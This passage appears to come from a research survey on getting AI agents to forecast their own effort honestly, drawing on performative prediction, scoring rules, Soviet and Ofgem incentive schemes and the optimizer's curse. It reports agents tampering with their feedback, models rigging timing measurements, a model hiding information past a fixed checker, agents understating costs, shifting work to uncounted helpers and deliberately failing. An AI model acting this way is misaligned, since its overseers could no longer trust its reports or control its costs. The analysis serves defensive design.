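Later research has mostly studied such effects under the name performative prediction, which *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces to work by Perdomo and colleagues in 2020. The field's central concept is a distribution map, which gives the data that would result from using each possible model. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the field seeks methods for producing models that perform well on the data they bring about. Performing well on that data is not enough for an effort penalty, because a predictor that forecasts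 4 is perfectly accurate on records that contain only runs costing 4.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem more directly. In its worst case, the sample a model learns from confirms the model's predictions while the wider population contradicts them. The paper proves limits on the resulting error and finds a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

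Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, instead try to discourage the change itself. They use past data to estimate how a recommender would alter its users' preferences, and penalise departures from changes they consider safe, such as those that would have occurred without the recommender. The equivalent for effort would be to penalise an agent when its mix of recorded jobs departs from the usual one, though the agent might have good reasons to take on different jobs.

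### Records from a fixed policy

A simple way to keep the agent from influencing the records is to collect them under a fixed policy that the agent did not choose. The designers could select the jobs, run each to completion and train the predictor only on those results. If finishing every high-cost run would use too many resources, they could finish a random one in ten and count each of those ten times. In the 4-or-16 example, the average would still be 10 over many runs.

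This remedy is weaker when the agent chooses plans unlike any in the records, as it may. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) warns that data collected under a different policy can lead to underestimated costs, again because the agent looks for the lowest estimate. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the predicted cost of actions that are unsafe or outside the data. An effort penalty could treat unfamiliar plans the same way, but this would discourage new plans that really do save effort.

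### The forecast another policy would have produced

Designers can also keep the agent's own runs as evidence but base the penalty on a hypothetical forecast. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with the example of a reward function in an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever function will be in the envelope in an hour can put its own there. If it must instead maximise the function that would have been there if it had never been turned on, replacing the contents achieves nothing.

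Applied to effort, the penalty uses the forecast that the predictor would have learned if a fixed, safe policy had produced the records:

forecast used = sum over histories of P(history | safe policy, environment) × forecast learned from that history

If the safe policy finishes and records every run of the 4-or-16 job, this forecast averages 10 even if the agent records only the runs that took 4. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the actual learned function is to make it more informative about the hypothetical one. An agent built this way went straight to the correct goal in both grid-world cases described above.

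The calculation needs a causal model that holds under both policies. If the high-cost runs leave no trace, the system may not be able to work out what the safe policy would have recorded. Everitt and colleagues add that the method can require a lot of computation, and that the agent may ignore a genuine correction if nobody would have made it under the safe policy. The agent's interest in information can also cause harm. In their example, an agent forcefully interrogates its user. Similarly, an agent that wants to learn about costs might run wasteful experiments.

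They also describe direct learning, in which the agent treats the true reward function as an unknown fact and all records as evidence about it. For effort, the designers would have to specify how likely each record is for each possible true cost. If they didn't account for the missing expensive runs, the forecast would be 4 again.

### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) separate the action an agent takes from the action it receives feedback on. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only the rating. The rating covers the action's long-term consequences, so training does not need to add up later rewards.

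Suppose an honest action deserves a rating of 2, while a tampering action deserves 1 but adds 8 to the next rating. Ordinary training compares 2 with 9 and reinforces tampering. Under decoupled approval, if the agent tampers with probability p, the average rating is 2 + 8p for the honest action and 1 + 8p for tampering. The honest action's average rating is still one point higher, so training favours it.

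Uesato and colleagues proved this result for tampering that adds the same amount to every rating. They tested the method in the simulated 3D worlds of *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), where the distance between two blocks stores the feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by moving the blocks. The task was to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

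| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

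Replacing rewards with approval produced most of the improvement, and decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by half or more. With policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly, decoupling brought tampering down to the 6 per cent that occurred even when the agent could not alter its feedback. The detector failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, tampering undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

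The method is less suited to a retrained cost predictor. Leaving out one job's expensive runs lowers the forecast for that job only, which violates the assumption behind the proof. If designers used the predictor to produce the ratings, the 4-or-16 job would receive 12 − 4 = 8 whenever the agent asked about it. A modest job with an honest score of 3 would still receive 3, so training would favour the wrong job. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes actions that raise only their own ratings.

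The experiment also relied on ratings from a network trained on the true rewards. A supervisor rating a plan under an effort penalty would already have to know roughly how much effort the plan would take, which is what the predictor was supposed to estimate.

A related experiment suggests that agents could also exploit a cost measured from a trial run. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality. A second model, whose weights stayed fixed, then decided on the loan, and the first model's reward depended on the quality of that decision. The first model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. An agent whose plans are tested by a fixed copy of itself might likewise learn to word them so that the copy does less work in the trial.

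Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend that the overseer approve plans based on whether they seem good, not on their observed results. An overseer who applies this to effort will not use measured costs to approve plans, so any mistakes in the overseer's own cost estimates will remain.

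## Charging the agent when its forecast misses the actual cost

Once an agent has finished a job, designers can compare its forecast with the actual cost and penalise it for the difference. This discourages understatement, but if the effort penalty is still based on the forecast, the agent can reduce that penalty by forecasting a lower cost. The forecast that minimises the two penalties combined is then usually lower than the cost the agent expects.

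The derivations below assume that the agent knows how likely each possible cost is and cannot change it.

### A penalty on the forecast and on its error

Suppose the agent loses

λ × forecast + μ × (forecast − actual cost)²

where μ (mu) sets how heavily errors count. On average, the squared error equals (forecast − mean cost)² plus the variance, which measures how widely the cost varies around its mean. Raising the forecast by a small amount therefore changes the expected penalty at a rate of λ + 2μ × (forecast − mean cost). The penalty is lowest where this rate is zero, so

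best forecast = mean cost − λ ÷ (2μ)

With a mean cost of 100, λ at 1 and μ at 0.05, the agent's best forecast is 90. Compared with an honest forecast of 100, it lowers the effort penalty by 10 points and raises the error penalty by 5.

Understating effort by 10 units matters little for a job that takes 1,000 but a great deal for a small one. In the earlier example, one job is worth 12 points and takes 10 units of effort, and a more modest job is worth 5 points and takes 2. With μ at 0.05, the agent scores highest by forecasting zero for either job. The larger job then scores 12 − 5 = 7 and the modest one 5 − 0.2 = 4.8, so the agent picks the larger job, although honest forecasts would favour the modest one by 3 points to 2. Raising μ to 0.5 reduces the understatement to 1 unit, and the modest job again scores higher, 3.5 to 2.5.

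A high μ can lead the agent to choose a plan that takes more effort because its cost is easier to predict. However well the agent forecasts, it also loses μ times the variance of the plan's cost. Suppose one plan always costs 110, while another averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20 (a variance of 400). Even at μ = 0.05, the agent loses 105 points with the first plan and 115 with the second, so it chooses the first.

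### A charge for overruns only

Designers who worry mainly about overspending might charge k points for every unit by which the actual cost exceeds the forecast, and nothing for a forecast that is too high. Raising the forecast by one unit then costs λ for certain and saves k if the cost turns out to be higher. The agent gains by raising its forecast until

probability that the actual cost exceeds the forecast = λ ÷ k

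At k = 4λ, the best forecast is the 75th percentile, the cost that the job exceeds one time in four. If costs follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, this is about 113, so the agent overstates its expected cost. At k = 2λ, it forecasts the median. If k is below λ, the best forecast is zero, because lowering the forecast by one unit reduces the penalty on predicted effort by λ and raises the overrun charge by at most k.

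The rule works badly for tasks that occasionally use far more tokens than usual. In the earlier example, a task usually uses 1 million tokens but uses 11 million one time in ten, for an average of 2 million. At k = 4λ the best forecast is 1 million, and above k = 10λ it is 11 million. No value of k makes the average the single best forecast.

The economist Martin Weitzman derived a more general version of this result in 1976. Weitzman's *The New Soviet Incentive Model* analyses a reform of the bonuses paid to Soviet enterprises, which used to understate what they could produce so that planners would give them easy targets. Under the reform, an enterprise chose its own target. Its bonus rose by β for each unit it added to the target, rose by α for each unit it produced above the target, and fell by γ for each unit it fell short, with α below β and β below γ. An enterprise that knew its output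 exactly did best to announce it. An uncertain one did best to choose the target that it would meet with probability

(γ − β) ÷ (γ − α)

Official guidance set α at least 30 per cent below β, and γ at least 30 per cent above β. When both differ from β by exactly 30 per cent, the probability is one half.

Replacing output with the negative of cost turns Weitzman's formula into the overrun charge, with β = λ, γ = k and α = 0. Weitzman himself suggested applying the scheme to costs, so that a government could get an early, honest estimate from a firm building a pilot nuclear reactor. Setting α to zero removes the reward for doing better than the target, so an agent that forecasts 113 units and could finish in 90 can use the remaining 23 on anything without extra charge.

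### Moving the effort penalty to the actual cost

The understatement disappears if the forecast no longer affects the effort penalty:

score = value − λ × actual cost − μ × (forecast − actual cost)²

The forecast now appears only in the last term, which has its lowest average when the forecast equals the mean cost. If the agent cannot influence the cost distribution, an honest forecast is therefore best, whatever the size of λ. By definition, the same is true if any other proper scoring rule replaces the squared error.

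Any positive μ is enough. In the first formula, halving μ doubles the understatement, but here it changes only how much the agent loses by being wrong. Designers can avoid most of the bias towards predictable plans by keeping μ small, although the agent may not learn much in training if the charge is very small.

The penalty must also suit the quantity the designers want to know. If it is the absolute difference between forecast and actual cost, instead of the squared difference, the median minimises the expected penalty. In the example where rare runs use far more tokens, the median is 1 million tokens. If the penalty is the squared difference between logarithms, a natural choice when costs vary enormously, the best forecast is about 1.27 million. The average is 2 million, so an agent that gives the best forecast under either rule understates the expected cost. SelfBudgeter's tying term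 also compared a declared budget with a measured length, but it gave the highest reward when the two differed.

Training on this score can also partly correct the selection effect. The charge applies only to chosen plans, so if the forecasts for those plans average 9 and the plans cost 10, the agent learns to raise its forecasts.

Honest forecasting is no longer the best policy if the forecast decides whether a job goes ahead, as with the manager who approves only forecasts of 5 or less. For the 12-point job that takes 10 units, an honest forecast still earns 0, but a forecast of 5 earns 12 − 10 − 25μ, which is positive if μ is below 0.08. This is a problem because designers want early forecasts partly so that they can stop plans that would take too much effort.

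### Ofgem's Information Quality Incentive

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, tried a scheme of this kind on the companies that run electricity and gas networks. The companies are regional monopolies, so Ofgem limits what they may charge, but they know more than Ofgem about what their work will cost. Under the Information Quality Incentive, which dates from 2004, each company forecast its own spending. The forecast selected a column from a menu, and the company's reward was

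additional income + incentive rate × (allowed spending − actual spending)

The table shows part of the menu for electricity and gas transmission from Ofgem's 2018 workshop slides, *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions*. "Totex" means total expenditure. Every figure except the incentive rate is a percentage of the baseline, which is Ofgem's own estimate of what the work should cost.

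| | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 | Forecast 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive rate | 50% | 48% | 45% | 43% |
| Allowed spending | 100 | 102.5 | 105 | 107.5 |
| Additional income | 2.50 | 1.19 | −0.25 | −1.81 |
| Reward if it spends 100 | 2.50 | 2.38 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| Reward if it spends 110 | −2.50 | −2.38 | −2.50 | −2.88 |
| Reward if it spends 120 | −7.50 | −7.13 | −7.00 | −7.13 |
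| Reward if it spends 130 | −12.50 | −11.88 | −11.50 | −11.38 |

Whatever the company spends, it does best if it had forecast that amount. A higher forecast raises its allowed spending, because Ofgem gave the company's figure a quarter of the weight, but it also reduces the additional income by enough to cancel the advantage.

The menu is in fact a charge on actual spending plus a squared-error rule. If a stands for actual spending minus 100, the rewards in the table follow

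reward = 2.5 − 0.5a + 0.00125a² − 0.00125 × (forecast − actual spending)²

The forecast appears only in the last term, as in the honest arrangement derived above, but the charge for errors is very small. A company that spends 100 after forecasting 120 loses half a per cent of the baseline. Ofgem gave a similar example from gas distribution, with a baseline of £100 million. A company that spent £85 million after forecasting £105 million received only £0.3 million less than if it had forecast correctly.

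In 2018, more than halfway through the price controls for three of the four types of network, Ofgem found that the companies' forecasts had been systematically higher than their expected spending, by 1 to 23 per cent across different groups of companies. Real savings could explain some of the gap. The National Audit Office's *Electricity networks* (2020), a review by the UK's public spending watchdog, also attributes the underspending partly to low inflation and low demand for new connections, but reports that Ofgem thought the companies had probably overstated some costs. The electricity companies expected to earn £1.38 billion from spending less than their allowances. The National Audit Office points out that a regulator with less information than the companies has difficulty telling inflated forecasts from real efficiency.

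These companies overstated their costs because a higher estimate could bring them a larger allowance, whereas a penalised agent has reason to understate its costs. The scheme's weakness is relevant to both. Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) explains that the incentive works only if the regulator's view of costs is independent of the company's, and concludes that for these networks it was not independent.

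Under the menu, a company would need only a little influence over Ofgem's baseline to gain from inflating its forecast. If a company expects to spend £100 million and the baseline is also £100 million, it earns £2.5 million by forecasting honestly. If it instead forecasts £120 million and this leads Ofgem to raise the baseline by just £1 million, it earns slightly more, about £2.53 million. A proper rule therefore gives little protection when the forecast can influence the standard used to judge it.

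Ofgem also changed the rule after the electricity distribution companies had submitted their plans. It had revised its method for estimating efficient costs, which would have left the companies still subject to the scheme with no upfront reward. It therefore raised the break-even point to 102.9 per cent of its estimate, which was worth £290 million to them. British Gas, which pays to use the networks, appealed to the UK's competition authority. The decision, *British Gas Trading Limited*, records agreement that the change could not have improved plans already submitted. British Gas argued that rewarding poor information would weaken the incentive for future forecasts, while Ofgem argued that companies would be less forthcoming in future if they lost their rewards because Ofgem had changed its own method. The authority partly upheld the appeal and reduced the companies' revenue by about £105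 million, according to *Electricity distribution*, an article by the economics consultancy Oxera.

In 2019 Ofgem decided to drop the scheme from the next price controls, partly because it was complex and often misunderstood. Weitzman had noted reports of Soviet enterprises struggling to understand theirs. Two mechanisms replaced it. The first sets a company's share of any saving or overspend according to how confidently Ofgem can estimate the costs without relying on the company's forecast. Ofgem initially assumed a share of 50 per cent for costs it could estimate with high confidence, using evidence such as past spending or competitive bids, and 15 per cent for the rest. The second, the Business Plan Incentive, rewards forecasts below an independent benchmark. It also charges companies 10 per cent of any poorly justified costs that Ofgem removes from their plans.

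Oxera's *RIIO-ED2 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* describes how Ofgem later extended the first mechanism to electricity distribution, with rates between 15 and 50 per cent. The Business Plan Incentive is still in use. In the latest decisions for transmission and gas networks, six of eight companies received rewards under it, and Ofgem allowed 85 per cent of the baseline spending they had requested, according to Oxera (2025). Ofgem thus no longer relies on a menu to get honest forecasts, but gives forecasts less weight where it cannot check them.

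### Training a model to state its confidence honestly

Language models can learn from a proper scoring rule, at least when they forecast whether their own answers are right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer a question and then state its confidence as a number q between 0 and 1. The reward was

1 − (q − 1)² for a correct answer, and −q² for a wrong one

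The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule from weather forecasting. Suppose an answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right. The average penalty is 0.16 for stating 0.8, 0.20 for stating 1, and 0.25 for stating 0.5.

The researchers trained the model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often be uncertain, then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

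| Training reward | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: correct | Other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The scoring rule nearly eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question used in training, with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions the error was still 21 percentage points, though that was less than half the error with the correctness reward. Most of the HotpotQA improvement came from the reward itself. When Damani and colleagues instead prompted the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts a Brier score from the correctness reward, and uses the confidence the model states during its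 reasoning as well as for its final answer.

This result is encouraging for setups where the forecast affects only the scoring rule. The experiment did not reward low confidence, so it did not test whether a model would stay honest if a low forecast also reduced its effort penalty.

Forecasting cost is harder in other ways too. The model stated its confidence after it had reasoned and answered, whereas an agent has to forecast its cost before it starts. An answer is also either right or wrong, so the Brier score never exceeds 1, while a cost has no such limit. In the example with rare expensive runs, 59 per cent of groups of five runs would contain no expensive one. In those groups, a forecast of 1 million tokens would look perfect and an honest forecast of 2 million would look too high, so the honest forecast would score better only over many groups.

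On HotpotQA, the model also used more tokens per question with the analysis of uncertainty (249) than without it (113). The model trained on correctness alone used 92.

### Stopping early or wasting effort

All three derivations assume that the agent cannot influence the cost, but most agents can. An agent can make its forecast come true by stopping early or by using up the rest of the predicted amount.

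When the effort penalty applies to the actual cost, with λ at 1, μ at 0.05 and a forecast of 100, an agent that can finish in 80 units loses 80 + 20 = 100 points if it does so, but 90 + 5 = 95 if it wastes another 10 units. Wasting some effort lowers the agent's total penalty whenever it would otherwise finish more than λ ÷ (2μ) below its forecast, which here is 10 units.

Suppose the agent has used 120 units, already more than it forecast, and needs 10 more to finish the job. Finishing would add 10 points to the effort penalty and 25 to the charge for error, so the agent would abandon the job even if finishing it were worth 30 points. Stopping early would make its forecast look more accurate.

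Reducing μ to 0.005 solves both problems in this example. The agent no longer gains by wasting effort, and finishing adds only 12.5 points to its penalties. But any other advantage the agent gets from a false forecast easily outweighs a charge that weak, as Ofgem's menu illustrates.

Weitzman regarded a similar effect as useful, because an enterprise that works harder to reach its target makes the target more reliable for planners. An agent trying to stay within its forecast may skip work instead. Suppose k is 4λ, but skipping a unit of work lowers the agent's score by only 2λ. The agent will skip work rather than overrun, and its best forecast falls from the 75th percentile to the median. Designers would see no overruns, but they would be worse off if the score did not fully count the quality of the work.

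A scoring rule can reward deliberate failure. Damani and colleagues replaced the Brier score with the logarithmic score, which is also proper but puts no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. An honest answer with a one-in-three chance of being right then earns about −0.30 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0. They tested this on a guessing game with five options, whose instructions also allowed an invalid answer with zero confidence. The model learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, so its calibration error and accuracy were both zero. With the Brier score, it guessed correctly 34 per cent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02.

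An agent that forecasts zero effort and does nothing has made a perfect forecast, so only the value of the job gives it a reason to start. An effort penalty therefore needs to leave the agent with a higher reward for a better answer, as the Brier score does. Under that score, an honest answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average, which rises with p.

An agent that controls its effort might also waste it on one job if designers use that job's actual cost to set the allowance for the next. Weitzman describes a similar ratchet problem, in which planners raise the next target after a good result, so enterprises hold back. Snowberger's 1977 comment, also titled *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, begins to analyse this problem over two periods. Ofgem's use of past spending as independent evidence carries the same risk.

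### Work that nobody counts

An agent can lower both its forecast and its measured cost by giving work to helpers that the measurement leaves out. Suppose a job would take the agent 10 units of work. It uses 1 unit to write instructions for another system, which does 8 units of the job, and does the remaining 2 itself. The job now takes 11 units, but the meter records only the agent's 3. A forecast of 3 earns full marks for accuracy, so no rule for scoring forecasts will discourage the agent from delegating this way.

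*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, a forum post, considers this problem for penalties on the computation an agent uses to think. Its author doubts that anyone could fully specify such a penalty. It would have to count thinking by helpers and successor systems without also penalising the agent for all the thinking that people do in future. A commenter pointed out that the agent could avoid the penalty by building a copy of itself without it.

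The author replies that even a penalty with a loophole might partly deter the agent from looking for it. At first the agent has no helpers and is penalised for its own search, so it may settle for the first acceptable plan and never look for the loophole. But the author acknowledges that this protection wears off. If the agent has a constant 1 per cent chance of finding the loophole at each step, it has a 63 per cent chance of finding it within 100 steps. Once it does, the penalty no longer restrains its search.

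Designers can block the simplest ways of shifting costs elsewhere by charging the agent for every model call and rented server it causes. This is fairly easy inside a company's own systems, where all calls go through one account, but much harder if the agent can use services that bill somebody else or persuade people to do the work.

### Errors in the measured cost

The actual cost has to be measured, and an agent may be able to change the measurement. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the AI testing organisation METR, describes models that interfered with the scoring of their work. In tasks that rewarded fast programs, some models tampered with the timing so that a program appeared to run far faster than it did.

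If the agent in the running example can make the meter show 2 units for a job that takes 10, it reduces its effort penalty by 8 points. It must also forecast 2 to avoid the charge for error, because an accurate forecast of 10 would now lose it 64μ points. A meter that regularly misses part of the work has the same effect without any tampering. The agent will learn in training to understate its costs, and comparing its forecasts with the measured costs will not reveal the problem.

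METR found that asking a model not to cheat made almost no difference on one task. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on one set of tasks as on another, perhaps because the model could see the whole scoring function in the first set. This suggests that the agent should not have access to the meter that measures its actual cost, or to the meter's code. METR also recommends fixing a flaw in the scoring once a model has exploited it, rather than penalising the model, because a penalty could teach it to hide what it does.

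## A frozen cost predictor trained separately from the agent

Checking forecasts against actual costs gives an agent better incentives, but the agent still supplies the forecast. Designers can instead train a separate model on the measured costs of past jobs and use its predictions in the effort penalty. The agent then gains nothing by understating its own forecast. If designers also freeze the model, the agent cannot lower the model's later predictions by keeping high-cost runs out of the records.

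The selection effect remains, because a search for the lowest forecast favours underestimated plans even if the agent has never influenced the predictor.

### Keeping the score away from the predictor

The simplest arrangement is a separate predictor that keeps learning from measured costs. It is rewarded for predicting 10 when a job takes 10, regardless of the effect on the agent's score, so training does not push its predictions downwards. The agent can still influence those predictions by choosing which runs are recorded.

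Freezing the predictor closes that route, but it only stops training from changing the parameters. An agent with write access to the file that stores them could still change them, so the designers also have to withhold that access.

A predictor can also sit inside the agent if the designers block the agent's score from training it. The score then trains the parts that choose actions, while measured costs train the predictor. This separation can fail if the predictor reads the agent's internal summary of a plan and the score can train that summary. Suppose the summary represents an expensive plan by the number 2, and the predictor multiplies this by 5 to get a forecast of 10. Training on the score may shift the 2 to 0.6, which lowers the forecast to 3 although the predictor still multiplies by 5. The bias can also return if designers train several complete agents and keep the one with the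 highest score, because this favours agents whose predictors happen to underestimate costs.

| Arrangement | Honest error | Selection effect | Bias learned from the score | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, still learning | Falls with good data | Remains | Removed from the predictor | Possible through records, inputs or files |
| Separate and frozen | Grows as the agent changes | Remains | Removed from the predictor | Possible through inputs or files |
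| Inside the agent, shielded from the score | Falls with good data | Remains | Removed only if the score cannot train the predictor's inputs | Possible through records, inputs or files |

### LeCun's fixed cost and trainable critic

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an agent that combines fixed and trainable parts. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module computes a single cost from those states. The actor looks for the sequence with the lowest cost.

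The cost module has two parts, as Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, so no training can change it, and it computes immediate discomfort such as damage to the agent. The critic is trainable and predicts what the intrinsic cost will be later on. One of the intrinsic costs that LeCun mentions is wasting energy, so this architecture can include an effort penalty:

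predicted effort = intrinsic cost of each predicted state, added up + critic's estimate for everything afterwards

Suppose a job takes 10 units of energy, 4 during the period that the world model simulates and 6 afterwards. If the world model wrongly predicts that the motors will be idle half the time, the first part of the forecast falls to 2. If the critic has learned mostly from short jobs, it may estimate the second part as 1. The forecast is then 3 instead of 10, even though the intrinsic cost hasn't changed. Hard-wiring the intrinsic cost protects the definition of effort, but the forecast also depends on the world model and the critic, which keep learning.

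The critic is trained on a suitable target, the intrinsic cost that followed each estimate, so an estimate of 1 for something that took 6 counts as an error. The actor's search changes only the plan and leaves the critic's parameters alone, but it can still find plans whose cost the critic or the world model underestimates.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, criticised the proposal in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). LeCun presents the architecture as a path to controllable, kind and empathetic AI. Byrnes argues that getting there would require solving a hard technical problem centred on the intrinsic cost. A fixed module preserves whatever its designers put into it, including their mistakes.

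The problem is easier for effort than for kindness, because energy can be measured with a meter in standard units. The designers could still leave something out, such as rented servers, and the better they protect the module, the harder it is to fix the omission.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply on the same forum, tentatively suggests changes to the architecture that might deal with Byrnes's objections. It also argues for studying the architecture even if nobody expects to build it, partly because researchers need practice at finding faults in alignment proposals written by AI.

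Byrnes's objection is about what the cost module measures. The selection effect would arise even if the module measured exactly the right thing, as long as the forecasts contained some error.

### The lowest of many forecasts

Suppose an agent compares n plans that all cost 100 units. The predictor's errors are independent of each other, average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. The lowest forecast is above some number x only if every forecast is above x, so

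probability that the lowest forecast is above x = (probability that one forecast is above x)ⁿ

If x = 60, two standard deviations below the true cost, a single forecast is above x about 97.7 per cent of the time. All forecasts are above 60 in 79 per cent of searches with 10 plans, but in only 10 per cent of searches with 100 plans. With 1,000 plans, at least one forecast below 60 is practically certain. Repeating this calculation for every x gives the average of the lowest forecast.

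| Plans compared | Average lowest forecast | Standard deviations below the true cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 69 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 50 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 35 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 4.86 |

Every plan in the table costs 100, so the search saves no effort. The understatement grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of n, but computers can compare very many plans.

The error can lead the agent to make a worse decision after comparing more plans. If each plan is worth 60 points and λ is 1, an accurate forecast gives a score of −40 and the agent should do nothing. After comparing 10 plans, the best one appears to score about −9, so the agent still does nothing. After comparing 100, the best one appears to score about 10, so the agent goes ahead, even though an accurate forecast would still give that plan −40.

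Because a frozen predictor's parameters are fixed, it also gives an underestimated plan the same low forecast every time, and reinforcement learning can train the agent to choose that plan regularly. If the errors were different each time, the plan would lose its advantage in the next search.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem for people choosing between investments or projects. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. The expected gap is smaller when the options' true values differ widely, because an option can then rank first by being better rather than by being overestimated.

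The understatement shrinks more slowly than the article first reported. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler fixed an error in their simulation of three options. When the true values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, rather than 0.22. In the effort example, the plans would take 80, 100 and 120 units. The agent picks the plan that takes the least effort 73 per cent of the time, and the forecast for the plan it picks is on average about 11 units too low. The understatement falls below 2 units only when the plans are three standard deviations apart, for example at 40, 100 and 160.

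### Correcting for the search

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with what was known beforehand. If actual costs and errors both follow bell curves, the corrected forecast is

average cost + (forecast − average cost) × V ÷ (V + E)

where V is the variance of the actual costs across plans and E is the variance of the errors. When every plan costs 100, V is zero and any forecast becomes 100, which is right. Now suppose the actual costs also have a standard deviation of 20. Half of the variation in the forecasts is then real and half is error. The lowest of 1,000 forecasts averages about 8, and the correction raises it to 54, which is what the chosen plan costs on average.

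If the predictor is equally reliable for every plan, the correction doesn't change their order by cost, but it can still stop the agent from choosing a plan that should score below doing nothing. If reliability varies between plans, the correction can also change their order. Suppose plans cost 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. A familiar plan has a forecast of 90 with an error of 5, and an unfamiliar one has a forecast of 80 with an error of 30. The corrected forecasts are about 91 and 94, so the familiar plan now has the lower predicted cost.

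To use the correction, the designers need to know the average cost of the plans the agent considers, how much those costs vary and how large the errors are, and they have to assume that the errors are unrelated to the actual costs. If every plan costs 100 but the designers believe that costs vary with a standard deviation of 20, the formula raises a forecast of 35 only to 68. Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post that recommends the method, raised this difficulty. One worried that the correction still relies on earlier estimates and might hide old mistakes.

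Getting a second estimate, an alternative discussed in *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), needs fewer assumptions. The agent chooses a plan using one predictor, and the penalty is based on the forecast of a second predictor whose errors are independent of the first's. In the example, the second forecast averages 100 however many plans the agent compared. But if the correlation between the two predictors' errors is 0.5, it averages about 68 after a search of 1,000 plans. The selection effect also returns if the agent uses the second forecast to choose its plan.

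Researchers who know the statistics still make the mistake. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the past decade of *Management Science*, the journal that had published Smith and Winkler's article. All but two used a model fitted to data to estimate the benefit of a decision rule. This method is known to give over-optimistic results when the rule was chosen because it looked good in that model. One common justification was that the models were accurate and stable, which a designer could easily say of a frozen cost predictor too.

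### Searches guided by predicted running time

Engineers already use cost predictors when they design neural networks for phones, cars and other devices. In neural architecture search, a program looks through thousands of network designs for one that is accurate and runs quickly. Measuring the latency (running time) of each design on the device is slow, so the program often uses a predictor trained on a sample of measurements. The search has no agent that could lie about its costs or tamper with the predictor, so the remaining sources of error are ordinary prediction mistakes and the selection effect.

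*What to expect of hardware metric predictors in NAS* (Laube, Mutschler and Zell, 2022) compared 18 predictors on ten combinations of device, metric, network type and task, and simulated how each would affect neural architecture search. Because of prediction errors, the searches generally did not select the best designs available. Measuring only the selected designs improved the results substantially. Still, when time was limited, a fast, inaccurate predictor was preferable to slow, accurate measurements.

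In *Searching on a Budget*, Capuano, Tiboni and colleagues (2025) fitted a latency predictor to an iPhone 13 mini using 20 measurements. A search algorithm then used the predictor to choose from 15,625 designs, and the researchers measured the chosen design's latency on the phone. Over ten repetitions, the chosen designs averaged a predicted latency of 0.2263 milliseconds and a measured latency of 0.2477, about 9 per cent higher. Nine of the ten were slower than predicted.

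This fits the selection effect but does not prove it, because the predictor might underestimate latency on that phone for every design, chosen or not. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have to measure some randomly drawn designs as well and compare the errors.

Capuano and colleagues also tested a method without a latency predictor. It used 10 of the 20 measurements to set the scale and the other 10 on candidate designs, then chose among the designs it had measured. Its choices averaged 0.2261 milliseconds, almost exactly the latency that the predictor had wrongly given for the designs chosen with it. On four other devices, using previously recorded latencies, the method again found faster networks than a predictor-based search. But those networks were less accurate, and the predictor-based search had the better overall balance of speed and accuracy.

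In *HiFi-LLP*, Sampath, Shomali and colleagues (2026) built a latency predictor that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. They ran searches under three latency limits on a desktop processor, using either their own predictor, an older one called BRP-NAS, or a mixed method that measured a design's latency whenever their predictor was too uncertain. The table gives the actual latency of the design chosen in each search.

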